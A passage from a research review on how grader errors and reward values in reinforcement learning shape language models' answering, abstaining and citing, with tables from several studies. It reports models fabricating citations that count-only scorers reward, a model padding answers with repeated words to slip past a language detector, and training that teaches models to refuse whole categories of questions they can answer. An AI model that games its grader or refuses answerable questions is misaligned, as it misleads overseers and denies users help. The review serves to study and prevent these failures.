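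Other methods discourage careless citing. The grader in *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) rewards citations that cover every step needed to reach the answer, but penalizes irrelevant ones so that the policy does not cite every document it finds. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) gives the policy its citation reward only if the final answer is correct.

### Scorers that only count citations

A scorer that never opens the sources cannot tell a real citation from an invented one. Naboulsi (2026) studied this problem in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, with hypotheses and analyses registered in advance. Twelve versions of open models answered 900 questions about law, science and medicine without searching. Three were base models, which had only learned to predict text, and nine had been trained further to be useful assistants.

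When the prompt asked for citations, the estimated share of the further-trained models' answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 34% to 74%. When the prompt asked only for a longer answer, the share was about 45%. Asking for citations lowered the base models' rate from 9% to 1%, mainly because they mostly stopped citing. Naboulsi later added three models, including one base model whose rate rose.

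Naboulsi then trained a simple scorer on the number of citations, their format, and how plausible their authors and publications looked. It had no information about whether the sources existed. Given pairs of answers from a different model family, it preferred the further-trained model's answer to the base model's 86% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure was 51.6%, close to chance, so the scorer was mostly rewarding the number of citations. But half of its training examples came from further-trained models, so it may have learned to recognise those models by how many citations they give. Developers' reward models may behave differently.

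Checking whether the sources existed was difficult. A program that looked them up in databases agreed with Naboulsi's labels on only 46% of a sample. Adding a language model with web access raised agreement to 96%, but calling every citation real would have scored 88%. On a second sample with more fabrications, the combined system was 72% accurate, compared with 55% for calling everything real. The system's results were also unstable. Partway through the study, the share of citations the model called fabricated rose from 37% to 49% and stayed there, although the mix of citations had hardly changed.

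The study does not prove that rewards cause fabrication, as Naboulsi acknowledges, because it compared existing models and did not vary the reward during training. Most of the increase appeared after the first stage of further training, in which models imitate example answers and receive no reward. Naboulsi also predicted that fabrication would rise most on questions with real but obscure sources, and it did not.

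The results could also arise because a model that has learned to follow instructions may supply citations on request even when it knows of none. The measure also counts an answer as fabricated if any of its citations is fake, so answers with more citations are more likely to be counted. A direct test would train the same model twice, once with a reward for the number of citations and once with a reward that also depends on whether the sources exist.

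## From verdict to reward, and the effect of random errors

A verdict affects training only after the training program turns it into a numerical reward. The reward values determine how likely an answer must be to be correct before it has a higher average reward than "I don't know". Grading errors can change that threshold as well as slow learning.

### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0 and "I don't know" earns *a*. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* on average, so answering earns more on average than "I don't know" when *p* is greater than *a*. Yue and Vance set *a* to 0.5, so answering earns more on average when the answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

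The same reasoning works for any three rewards. Answering pays when

p > (reward for abstaining − reward for a wrong answer) / (reward for a right answer − reward for a wrong answer)

The policy tries both answering and abstaining, and training makes whichever earns more reward on average more likely, so the policy doesn't need to calculate p. If a training question is repeated, the policy can also learn the right answer, which raises p. The threshold therefore matters most for new questions, where the policy can rely only on its own uncertainty.

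Many tests give 0 both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". The threshold is then 0, so any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random date is right about once in 365 tries, so guessing still scores higher on average than abstaining.

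Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. They argue that developers who optimise for such scores produce models that guess. Searching the web does not remove the incentive, because guessing still improves the expected score when the search doesn't settle the question. Their argument is mathematical, and they did not train models to test it.

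"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating in each question how confident the model should be before it answers. If this threshold is t, a correct answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. At 75%, the paper lists a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3. A single model could then answer more or less readily depending on the threshold in the question.

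The formula also helps to explain some results of earlier training methods:

| Reward scheme | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Answering pays when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong grading | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yue and Vance | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| KnowRL, main terms only | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.67 |
| Kalai and colleagues, 90% threshold | 1 | 0 | −9 | 0.9 |
| Binary retrieval-augmented reward, short questions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

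KnowRL's high threshold helps explain why its published model declined almost every SimpleQA question, since its starting model had been right on only about 2% of them. With the binary reward, no answer can earn more than "I don't know", so the incentive to answer has to come from other parts of the training, such as the penalty for drifting from the frozen starting copy.

### Three rewards instead of two

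Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, tested a reward that distinguishes abstaining from being wrong, giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. The confidence threshold for answering is 0.5, the same as Yue and Vance's. The two schemes are equivalent in GRPO, because doubling Yue and Vance's rewards and subtracting 1 gives the *TruthRL* rewards and leaves the advantages unchanged.

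Suppose a group of eight contains two right answers, four wrong ones and two replies of "I don't know". The mean reward is −0.25, so "I don't know", which scores 0, is above average and becomes more likely. With four right answers and two wrong ones, the mean is +0.25 and "I don't know" becomes less likely. A two-valued reward that gives −1 to everything except a right answer can never favour abstaining.

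Wei and colleagues trained models with both rewards on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. The table shows the percentages for Llama-3.1-8B, with and without retrieved documents:

| Training | With documents: right | Wrong | Declined | Without documents: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 |
| Two-valued reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0.0 |
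| Three-valued reward | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 |

The results without documents support the argument about guessing. The two-valued reward eliminated refusals, which had made up 15.4% of replies, but right answers rose by only 2.7 points while wrong ones rose by 12.7. The three-valued reward cut wrong answers by almost two thirds and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. With documents, the three-valued reward also improved accuracy, though less than the two-valued reward did. Two other evaluation models gave similar results for the policy trained with documents.

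Changing the reward for "I don't know" moved the policy in the direction that the threshold predicts:

| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.50 removed 7.5 points of wrong answers and only 1.1 points of right ones. Raising it to 0.75 removed more right answers than wrong ones. Wei and colleagues prefer a reward of 0 for "I don't know", which gave the best truthfulness score (the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones). But this score also counts "I don't know" as 0, which favours that setting. If each refusal counted as half a point, the 0.5 reward would score higher, at 51.6 against 49.2. The best reward depends on how useful an honest refusal is to users.

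The choice of grader mattered even more. When Wei and colleagues replaced the grading model used in training with a simple rule-based checker, the policy declined about 96% of the questions, answered 3.6% wrongly, and got almost none right. A checker that rejects too many right answers can have this effect even when the rewards are sensible.

### How errors move the threshold

The size of the effect follows from a simple calculation, which is an illustration and not a published result. It assumes that the grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is right, and that the grader always recognises "I don't know". Let FP be the false positive rate and FN the false negative rate. On average, a right answer earns 1 − FN and a wrong one earns FP. An answer with probability p of being right therefore earns

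p(1 − FN) + (1 − p)FP = FP + pJ

where J is Youden's index, 1 − FP − FN. Answering pays when this is more than a. If J is positive, that means

p > (a − FP) / J

With a reward of 0.5 for "I don't know", the thresholds are:

| Grader | False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Answering pays when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Lenient | 30% | 5% | 0.65 | 0.31 |
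| Strict | 2% | 40% | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Equal error rates | 20% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Very lenient | 50% | 5% | 0.45 | 0 |
| Very strict | 2% | 50% | 0.48 | 1.00 |

The lenient and strict graders have similar values of J but would train very different models, because the lenient one rewards guesses that are probably wrong and the strict one discourages answers that are probably right. When the two error rates are equal, their effects on the threshold cancel out and it stays at 0.5.

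When either error rate is high enough, the policy's confidence no longer affects whether it should answer. A guess that is sure to be wrong earns at least as much as abstaining once the false positive rate reaches a, and an answer that is sure to be right earns no more than "I don't know" once the false negative rate reaches 1 − a.

Experiments on factual questions show shifts in the same directions. Policies trained with Yue and Vance's lenient grader learned to answer every question, and Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training with an answer key. When Yue and Vance added random rejections to an answer key, policies abstained more, and their matching program's wrong rejections on NQ-open had a similar effect on Llama.

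A developer who knew both error rates could restore the threshold of 0.5 by setting the reward for "I don't know" to FP + J/2, which would be about 0.63 for the lenient grader and 0.31 for the strict one. But if the grader is lenient about some subjects and strict about others, no single value works for every subject.

### Why random errors weaken the learning signal

Grader errors also weaken the training signal that favors right answers over wrong ones. The difference in reward between them is 1 with a perfect grader and averages (1 − FN) − FP, which is J, with a faulty one. The lenient grader in the table would leave 65% of the original difference.

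The false positive rate also adds the same average bonus to every answer, right or wrong. Gupta and Joshi point out that subtracting the group's mean reward removes this bonus and leaves a signal scaled by J. The bonus does not cancel when an answer is compared with "I don't know", whose reward is fixed, so errors can move the threshold for answering even when they only weaken the preference for right answers over wrong ones.

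GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average difference in advantage between a right and a wrong answer is then J/σ. Since σ depends on how often the grader accepts an answer, two graders with the same J can give signals of different strengths.

If the policy gets a question right 10% of the time and the group of answers is very large, the difference in advantage is 2.16 with the strict grader and 1.35 with the lenient one, although the lenient grader has the higher J. If the policy gets the question right 90% of the time, the lenient grader gives the larger difference, 2.04 compared with 1.16 for the strict one. A perfect grader gives 3.33 in both cases.

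Rad and colleagues used this result to predict the course of training. They assume small training steps, large groups and answers that are either right or wrong. If w is the probability of a wrong answer and η is the learning rate, then in the simplest case

rate of change of w = −η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²

Every factor apart from J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- **J above zero:** wrong answers become rarer and eventually disappear. A lower J makes this slower. At J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect grader.
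- **J at zero:** the verdicts contain no information about correctness, so accuracy has no tendency to rise or fall.
- **J below zero:** the grader favours wrong answers, and they take over.

Rad and colleagues summarise the case where J is positive as "rate, not fate", meaning that errors change the speed of learning but not the final accuracy. This has limits even within their theory. If the policy never produces a right answer to a question, training has none to reinforce. If training includes a penalty for drifting from the frozen starting copy, the policy's accuracy settles somewhere between its starting level and 100%. With a heavy penalty, the improvement is roughly proportional to J/σ, so a worse grader can lower the final accuracy however long training lasts.

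The theory also leaves out abstention. A policy that can earn a fixed reward for "I don't know" may learn to answer too many questions or too few, even if J is well above zero.

### Experiments with deliberate errors

Researchers have tested these predictions by starting with a reliable checker and reversing some of its verdicts at random. The main experiments used code and mathematics, so they do not show how much random error is tolerable when training on factual answers.

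Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs, using 10,239 problems and groups of eight answers. They left out the drift penalty and ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps. The last column shows how many of 594 new problems the models solved on the first attempt, as judged by error-free tests:

| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
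| Before training | – | – | 12.8 |
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6 |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4 |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. The claim that errors only slow learning has weaker support, because the models trained with errors were still behind when training stopped. Rad and colleagues say they do not know where longer runs would have ended.

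False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J, probably because the model started with low accuracy. About 13 of its first 100 programs would be right. With 70% false negatives, the checker would accept about four of those and no wrong ones. With 70% false positives, it would accept all 13, along with about 61 wrong programs. Rad and colleagues instead cite their formulas for late training, but those formulas predict faster learning when there are no false negatives, the opposite of what they observed. The gap was only 1.4 points, and it could shrink or reverse for a model that starts out mostly right.

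Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, examined how errors are spread across answers. They trained models on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests, and used the share of tests passed as the main reward. In one version, a random error reversed all the test results for a whole group of eight programs. In others, it affected one program at a time, one test across the group, or a single test result. The table gives the best average score on 90 new problems, in percent, with an error rate of 10%:

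| What each error reversed | Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.0 | 90.5 |
| All results for a group | 89.1 | 90.0 |
| One test for the whole group | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| All results for one program | 86.4 | 86.6 |
| A single test result | 85.4 | 87.5 |

Errors that affected a whole group lowered performance by at most 1.4 points, while the others lowered it by 3.0 to 4.6. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, but the difference may have a mathematical explanation. Reversing all the results in a group reverses every advantage. At a 10% error rate, 90% of groups push the policy in the right direction and 10% push it in the opposite direction, which leaves 80% of the signal on average. If all the programs in a group had the same score, their scores are still equal after the reversal, so the group cannot push the policy in the wrong direction.

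Errors in grading individual answers create reward differences between answers that deserve the same reward. With 0-or-1 rewards and a 10% error rate, about 57% of groups of eight wrong answers would have at least one accepted by mistake. Random errors don't push the model in a consistent direction, but they make each update less reliable.

For Qwen3-8B, Plesner and colleagues also raised the rate of whole-group errors. Averaged over two late checks, the score stayed within 1 point of error-free training up to a 20% error rate, was 2 points lower at 30%, and fell substantially at error rates of 40% and above. The margin of error at 20% ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so this does not show that a 20% error rate is harmless. The penalty for omitting a properly marked block of code stayed accurate throughout, so some of the improvement may come from learning the format.

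They ran one small test outside code, using multiple-choice science questions. Qwen3-8B answered 54.0% correctly before training, 60.0% after error-free training and 60.3% after training with 30% whole-group errors. This task is closer to factual question answering than coding is, but each setting was run only once, and the model only had to choose among listed answers.

Gupta and Joshi report results from two further studies. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025), Lv, Xie and colleagues reversed the rewards for whole questions in mathematics training. With 40% of questions reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 75.9% without errors. At 50%, where J is zero, Qwen did not learn. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although J was still 0.4.

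The other study, *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025), found that independent random errors caused losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. Its main aim was to correct the training update for known error rates.

### Why some studies find noise harmless and others costly

Part of the disagreement comes from the training setup. El Mansouri and colleagues used a drift penalty and a fixed amount of training, and left out GRPO's usual cap on the size of each update. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring the cap in a short test raised the score under noise by about 6 points. The remaining loss is consistent with Rad and colleagues' theory, which predicts full recovery only if there is no drift penalty and training runs long enough.

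The starting model matters too, as Lv and colleagues' results for Qwen and Llama show. Some models improve even when the reward contains no information. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but the test may have been in Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A high score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model learned from a noisy grader.

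The kind of error may matter more than either. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a question came up, so a mistake in one round could be offset in the next, but a false reference answer leads to the same wrong verdicts every time. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Zhu and Kang (2026), who replaced correct mathematics answers with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. This lowered scores by 1.5 points on average when 10% of the answers were replaced, and by 9.8 points when all of them were. These figures may understate the harm from false answers, since 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers turned out to be right.

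Language-model graders can also do more damage than the theory of random errors predicts. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in separate runs with two graders that judged whether each program would pass its tests. The policy's best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 70.4% with a four-billion-parameter one. With the smaller grader, the policy's score later fell to 65.2% while the scores the grader gave kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which graders that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than before training. On equal numbers of right and wrong answers, 81% accuracy means a J of 0.62. If the errors were random, that should only slow learning.

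## When the grader is wrong about a whole kind of question

Random errors affect unrelated answers, so their effects partly cancel out. A real grader may make the same mistake on many similar questions, and Plesner and colleagues note that their experiments with random errors do not model this. A grader has a blind spot when it rejects most correct answers to one kind of question.

Yue and Vance conducted the most direct study of blind spots in factual training. They ran their training recipe 814 times with different graders, then tested which of the graders' judgements had changed the policy's behaviour on new questions.

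### The graders and their strictness

The policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, answered short questions from memory. Each run drew its training questions from one of three datasets: TriviaQA, NQ-open, or the questions about the best-known subjects in PopQA. The main graders were:

- an answer key, applied by a matching program
- five open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters, which did not see the reference answer
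- two better-informed graders: Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the reference answer, and Qwen3.5-9B with it
- artificial graders, whose mistakes the researchers chose themselves
- the untrained policy's own majority vote.

The open models estimated the probability that each answer was correct and accepted the answer if that probability was above a threshold. The table shows three thresholds for Qwen3.5-9B when it graded the untrained Llama policy's answers to PopQA questions without access to the reference.

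| Setting | Threshold | Answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 | 80% | 13% | 49% |
| Moderate (accepts as many answers as the key) | 0.80 | 64% | 26% | 18% |
| Strict (accepts about 35%) | 0.98 | 37% | 56% | 2% |

At the default setting, wrong guesses received so much reward that the policies learned to answer almost everything. A higher threshold fixes this but rejects many right answers. About 83% of these answers were right, so any grader that accepts only 37% must reject at least about 55% of the right ones (1 − 0.37/0.83), though graders differ in which ones they reject.

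At the strict setting, the grader can reject an answer even when it gives that answer a high probability of being right. Qwen3.5-9B gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being the capital of the Roman Republic, which was too low to pass. When Yue and Vance asked it the TriviaQA questions directly, it correctly answered 67–81% of those on which it had rejected a right answer.

### Verdicts on single answers

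When a grader accepted a wrong answer, the policy often memorised it, but only for that question. On training questions, graders accepted their own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other graders did. On new questions the difference was 3 points.

The result was even clearer with a grader whose mistakes had no pattern, which accepted an arbitrary but fixed 35% of wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions but only 35–36% of those to new questions, the rate expected by chance. The policy memorised accepted wrong answers because each question appeared about five times in a run. When the number of appearances was held constant, 100 more training steps made almost no difference.

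When a grader consistently accepts certain wrong answers, the model does not necessarily learn to give them more often, even on the training questions. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes training on programming tasks whose tests always accepted certain wrong programs. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong stayed flat throughout training.

Correct verdicts had little effect on new questions either. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with the untrained policy under a simple rule. The rule sampled 32 answers to each question and abstained where the fewest agreed, matching the trained policy's abstention rate. On a 100-point scale, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below the rule, those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 above it, and those trained with the grader that had the reference scored 1.0 above it. Neither gain was statistically significant.

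Training changed a few answers. The table shows the changes per 100 new questions, and its last column compares the net change with that of policies trained on their own vote, which contains no outside knowledge.

| Grader | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Net gain over own vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B with the reference | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
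| Own vote | 0.8 | 1.1 | – |

A knowledgeable grader therefore added about one correct answer per hundred. It can only choose among answers that the policy already gives, and it is not available when the policy gets a new question. The policy mostly learned to abstain when it was unsure, without first sampling 32 answers.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, partly agree. They used the same two policies and datasets, plus a third model. Of the questions that policies trained to abstain declined to answer, the untrained model had got 84.3% wrong. A confidence measure applied to the untrained model's answers did equally well, at 84.6%.

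Zhang and colleagues found a larger gain in knowledge than Yue and Vance did. Training only for correct answers raised accuracy on new questions by 2.4 to 5.9 points. Zhang and colleagues used 5,000 to 10,000 training questions and let the models reason in writing, whereas Yue and Vance used 750 and allowed only a few words. Yue and Vance's figure of one answer in a hundred therefore probably reflects their small training run and short replies rather than a general limit.

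### Twelve answers about former states

Of the 750 PopQA training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state, such as Yugoslavia. The untrained Llama policy answered 12 correctly, and the strict Qwen3.5-9B grader rejected 11 of those.

To measure the effect, Yue and Vance wrote questions about the capitals of 270 other former states and 65 present-day countries. Before training, Llama could name 187 of the former capitals and all 65 present-day ones. After training, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of those 187 and only 1% of the 65. It no longer named the capital of the Roman Empire, which it had got right in all 32 samples before training, but it still named Kazakhstan's.

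Three other strict graders had similar effects. Across all four, Llama refused questions about 89–98% of the former capitals it had known, and Qwen refused 53–82%. Strictness alone explains part of this. When the researchers graded with an answer key and randomly rejected enough answers to match the overall abstention rate, Llama still refused 50% of these questions and Qwen 19%.

To isolate the rest, they copied one strict grader's rejections onto the training questions and changed only its verdicts on the twelve former capitals:

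| Of the twelve right answers, rejected | Llama refuses | Qwen refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure averages only two runs, but in both models every run with all twelve rejected refused more than every run with none rejected.

A developer would probably notice a problem with the strict setting, because it lowered Llama's score on new PopQA questions from 80.7 before training to 69.0. The moderate setting is more worrying because it looks like a good choice. Llama scored about the same as at the default setting and gave a third as many wrong answers. When the researchers repeated the experiment at the moderate setting, Llama refused 5% of the former-capital questions when all twelve answers were accepted (0%, 1% and 13% in the three runs) and 90% when all twelve were rejected (79%, 93% and 100%).

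Ordinary graders had less consistent effects at the moderate setting, where blind spots are a risk but not a certainty. Llama refused an average of 42% of the questions about former capitals after training with Qwen3.5-9B as the grader and 38% with Mistral-Nemo, but single runs ranged from 10% to 68%. With the other two graders, the averages were 3% and 7%.

### Why a few rejections became a rule

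The policies were often stricter about former states than their graders were. When Llama named the correct capital, the strict OLMo grader rejected 84% of its answers for former states and 46% for present-day countries. The policy trained with that grader refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day countries. Llama also refused to name 62–95% of the former capitals that its own strict grader would have accepted.

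The reward for abstaining may help explain this. The policy does not have the grader's verdict on a new answer when it responds, but it can recognise the kind of question. If the grader rejects none of the twelve right answers, about 12 of the 17 training questions on former capitals earn a reward, an average of 0.71. If it rejects four, 8 of 17 do, and the average falls to 0.47, just below the 0.5 for "I don't know". This simple calculation fits Llama's jump from 31% to 85%, but Yue and Vance did not test it, and Qwen's increase was more gradual.

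Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found a related pattern in mathematics. They compared the update that training would make with correct labels to the update from faulty ones. Reversing up to 30% of the labels at random left the direction of the update intact, but reversing the same share by a rule that applied to every question changed it. Because all questions update the same model, a question's own verdicts accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Unrelated errors cancel out across a large batch, while errors with something in common add up. Wilson and colleagues also expect errors to build up when training returns to the same question repeatedly, which would fit the memorised wrong answers.

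Training had a much larger effect on whether the policies answered than on whether they could name the right capital. Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", so that the policy had to give its best answer. Llama, trained with the strict Qwen3.5-9B grader, then correctly named 94% of the former capitals it had refused to name. Across the four strict graders, the figure was 95% for Llama and 90% for Qwen.

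A policy that cannot abstain may respond to false rejections differently. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on arithmetic with a checker that rejected every answer written in English. Training was slow at first, but both models improved after one learned to answer in Chinese and the other learned to insert repeated words that got past the language detector. Changing the form of an answer doesn't help if the grader rejects everything in one subject. Egashira and colleagues point out that the policy then learns nothing useful in that subject. If "I don't know" earns a reward, refusing is the best response there.

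### Why ordinary measurements miss the loss

Questions about former capitals make up very little of a typical test. Llama could answer correctly only 11 such questions among the 750 in the regular test, so refusing all 11 would raise its abstention rate by about 1.5 percentage points.

Other changes can easily hide the loss of a category. At the experiment's moderate setting, the policies that lost the category abstained on 6% of test questions, and those that kept it abstained on 8%. Their average scores against the answer key were 71.4 and 74.1, a smaller gap than the spread between runs in the higher-scoring group.

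Training with strict graders also shifted refusals from some kinds of question to others without increasing the total. Out of every 100 new questions, the resulting policies refused 25.5 that they knew the answer to, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with random rejections and the same overall abstention rate.

A grader's average error rate can be just as uninformative. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four mathematics checkers on rewritten versions of correct answers. One widely used checker accepted 80% of them overall, but it rejected 37% of the answers that had harmless changes to spacing or punctuation and contained no unreduced fractions. Xin did not train models with these checkers.

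Using several graders did not solve the problem either. Yue and Vance trained policies with a majority vote of five models, set to accept 35% of answers. The vote separated right from wrong answers better than its members did, but it rejected ten or eleven of the twelve former capitals. Qwen then refused 85% of the former capitals it had known, and Llama 95%. The graders tended to reject the same answers. On PopQA, when one of four graders rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. A more lenient vote would have rejected only two to four of the twelve, but Yue and Vance did not train a policy with it.

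### How widely the result applies

As with former capitals, the strict graders rejected many right answers to questions of the form "In what country is X?". After training with these graders, Llama refused 83% of new questions of this kind that it had reliably answered before training, compared with 42% after equally strict random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key. For Qwen, the figures were 52%, 27% and 4%. At the moderate setting, however, Llama refused no more often than with random rejections.

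Both categories come from PopQA, and most combinations of policy and grader had two to six runs. All the policies gave short answers and were trained through small add-on modules. In 446 further runs with three smaller models, blind spots spread more weakly. The researchers also looked for blind spots in graders of open-ended requests, where a policy might refuse harmless ones. They trained no models there because the false rejections did not cluster in any category, so it remains unknown whether blind spots spread in longer answers.

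Another model, Sonnet, marked many of the answers right or wrong, although it was also one of the graders. This overlap is unlikely to explain the main result, because the capitals test used a list of accepted answers written in advance. Human annotators also agreed with 93% of the 189 sampled Sonnet verdicts that they could settle.

The loss depends on how the developer teaches abstention. When Yue and Vance left the graders at the default threshold and raised the reward for "I don't know" to 0.85, the loss on questions about former capitals was no greater than with an answer key at the same abstention rate. But the Qwen policy still gave wrong answers to 33% of new questions when trained with Qwen3.5-9B as the grader, compared with 16% with the answer key.

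### An answer key that taught general refusal

A grading program can reject right answers, just as a grading model can. On NQ-open, the answer key rejected more than a third of right answers. These mistakes were spread over all kinds of question, and the policies learned to refuse in general. Llama abstained on 70% of questions, and four of six Qwen runs ended with the model answering "I don't know" to everything.

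Two earlier studies support the view that NQ-open's stored answers are too narrow. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), text matching scored GPT-4 at 61.8% on Natural Questions, the source of NQ-open, while people scored it at 80.3%. The scores were much closer on TriviaQA, at 82.1% and 86.8%. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) found that most false rejections on NQ-open came from differences in wording.

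But the faulty key was probably not the only cause of the Qwen failures. One of two Qwen runs in which the grader was given the reference answer also ended in total refusal. Qwen's accuracy on this dataset was relatively low. Before training, only 26% of its answers matched the key when it had to answer every new question. Answering everything would therefore score about 0.26 on average, well below the 0.5 for "I don't know".

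Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how a policy in this position can end up refusing even questions it can answer. Let s be the probability that it answers. The push from the reward and the pull back towards the frozen starting copy are both multiplied by s(1 − s), which is 0.25 when s is 50% but about 0.01 when s is 1%. Once the policy rarely answers, neither does much to bring it back. In one test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model took fewer than ten training steps to stop answering questions it could still solve. Che and colleagues suggest requiring an answer and a stated confidence every time during training, and withholding doubtful answers only afterwards.

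Their theory explains the general refusal in the failed runs better than it explains those runs' other results. When the researchers blocked "I don't know", the four Qwen policies trained with the answer key answered only 4% of new questions correctly, down from 26% before training. These policies had lost much of their ability to answer, unlike the ones that refused questions about former capitals.

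### Rewarding the policy's own majority answer

If a grader's knowledge adds so little, the policy may be able to supply its own answer key. Yue and Vance tested this as follows:

1. Before training, the policy answers each training question 32 times.
2. If at least 20 answers agree, that answer becomes the key, whether or not it is true.
3. If fewer than 20 agree, no answer earns a reward, and only "I don't know" earns 0.5.
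4. Training proceeds as usual, with these keys fixed.

This needs 24,000 short answers and no other model. The table compares the resulting scores on new questions with the scores from the ordinary answer key. The last column shows how many of the 32 answers had to agree before the majority answer was right at least half the time.

| Policy and dataset | Own vote | Answer key | Agreement needed |
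|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PopQA | 71.2 | 71.4 | 13 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 65.9 | 69.3 | 29 |
| Qwen, NQ-open | 57.7 | 55.1* | 23 |
| Llama, PopQA | 82.9 | 83.7 | 8 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 80.5 | 81.0 | 16 |
| Llama, NQ-open | 60.9 | 59.8 | 14 |

*Leaves out the four runs that refused everything.

Policies trained on their own vote averaged 0.2 points below those trained on the answer key, and none of the 18 runs ended with the policy refusing every question. They also still answered most questions about former capitals, with Qwen refusing 9% and Llama 11%. They beat the answer key on NQ-open, but that key was faulty. Knowledge in the grader still had some value. Over all the combinations tested, policies trained with Sonnet averaged 2.0 points more than those trained on their own vote, and policies whose grader saw the reference averaged 3.1 more.

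Using a majority vote of Qwen's own answers as the grader failed on TriviaQA because the model was overconfident. When 20 to 25 of its 32 answers agreed, the majority answer was right only 47% of the time, yet training rewarded it. The trained model then abstained on only 12% of new questions and gave 28 wrong answers per hundred. In two runs that required 27 matching answers, it scored as well as it did with the answer key. But choosing that threshold requires some questions with known answers, so the method is not entirely free of labels. Even with 100 such questions, the estimated threshold for Qwen on TriviaQA ranged from 15 to 31.

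Other researchers, working mostly in mathematics, have found rewards based on agreement among a model's own answers less stable. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) saw performance rise and then fall with every such reward they tested, though small datasets prevented the collapse. These rewards reinforce the answers the model already tends to give, so they help only where its confidence matches its accuracy. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) adds that when the majority answer is wrong, the right one can disappear from the model's samples early in training.

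In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), the majority answers became less accurate during training, which reinforced the model's mistakes. Removing the wrong answers kept performance stable. Yue and Vance avoided this cycle by taking the vote once, before training. They also rewarded abstention when agreement was low, used a fairly heavy drift penalty and stopped after 120 steps. They did not test which of these choices kept the model's own vote from failing in the same way.

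## When the model learns to trigger the grader's mistakes

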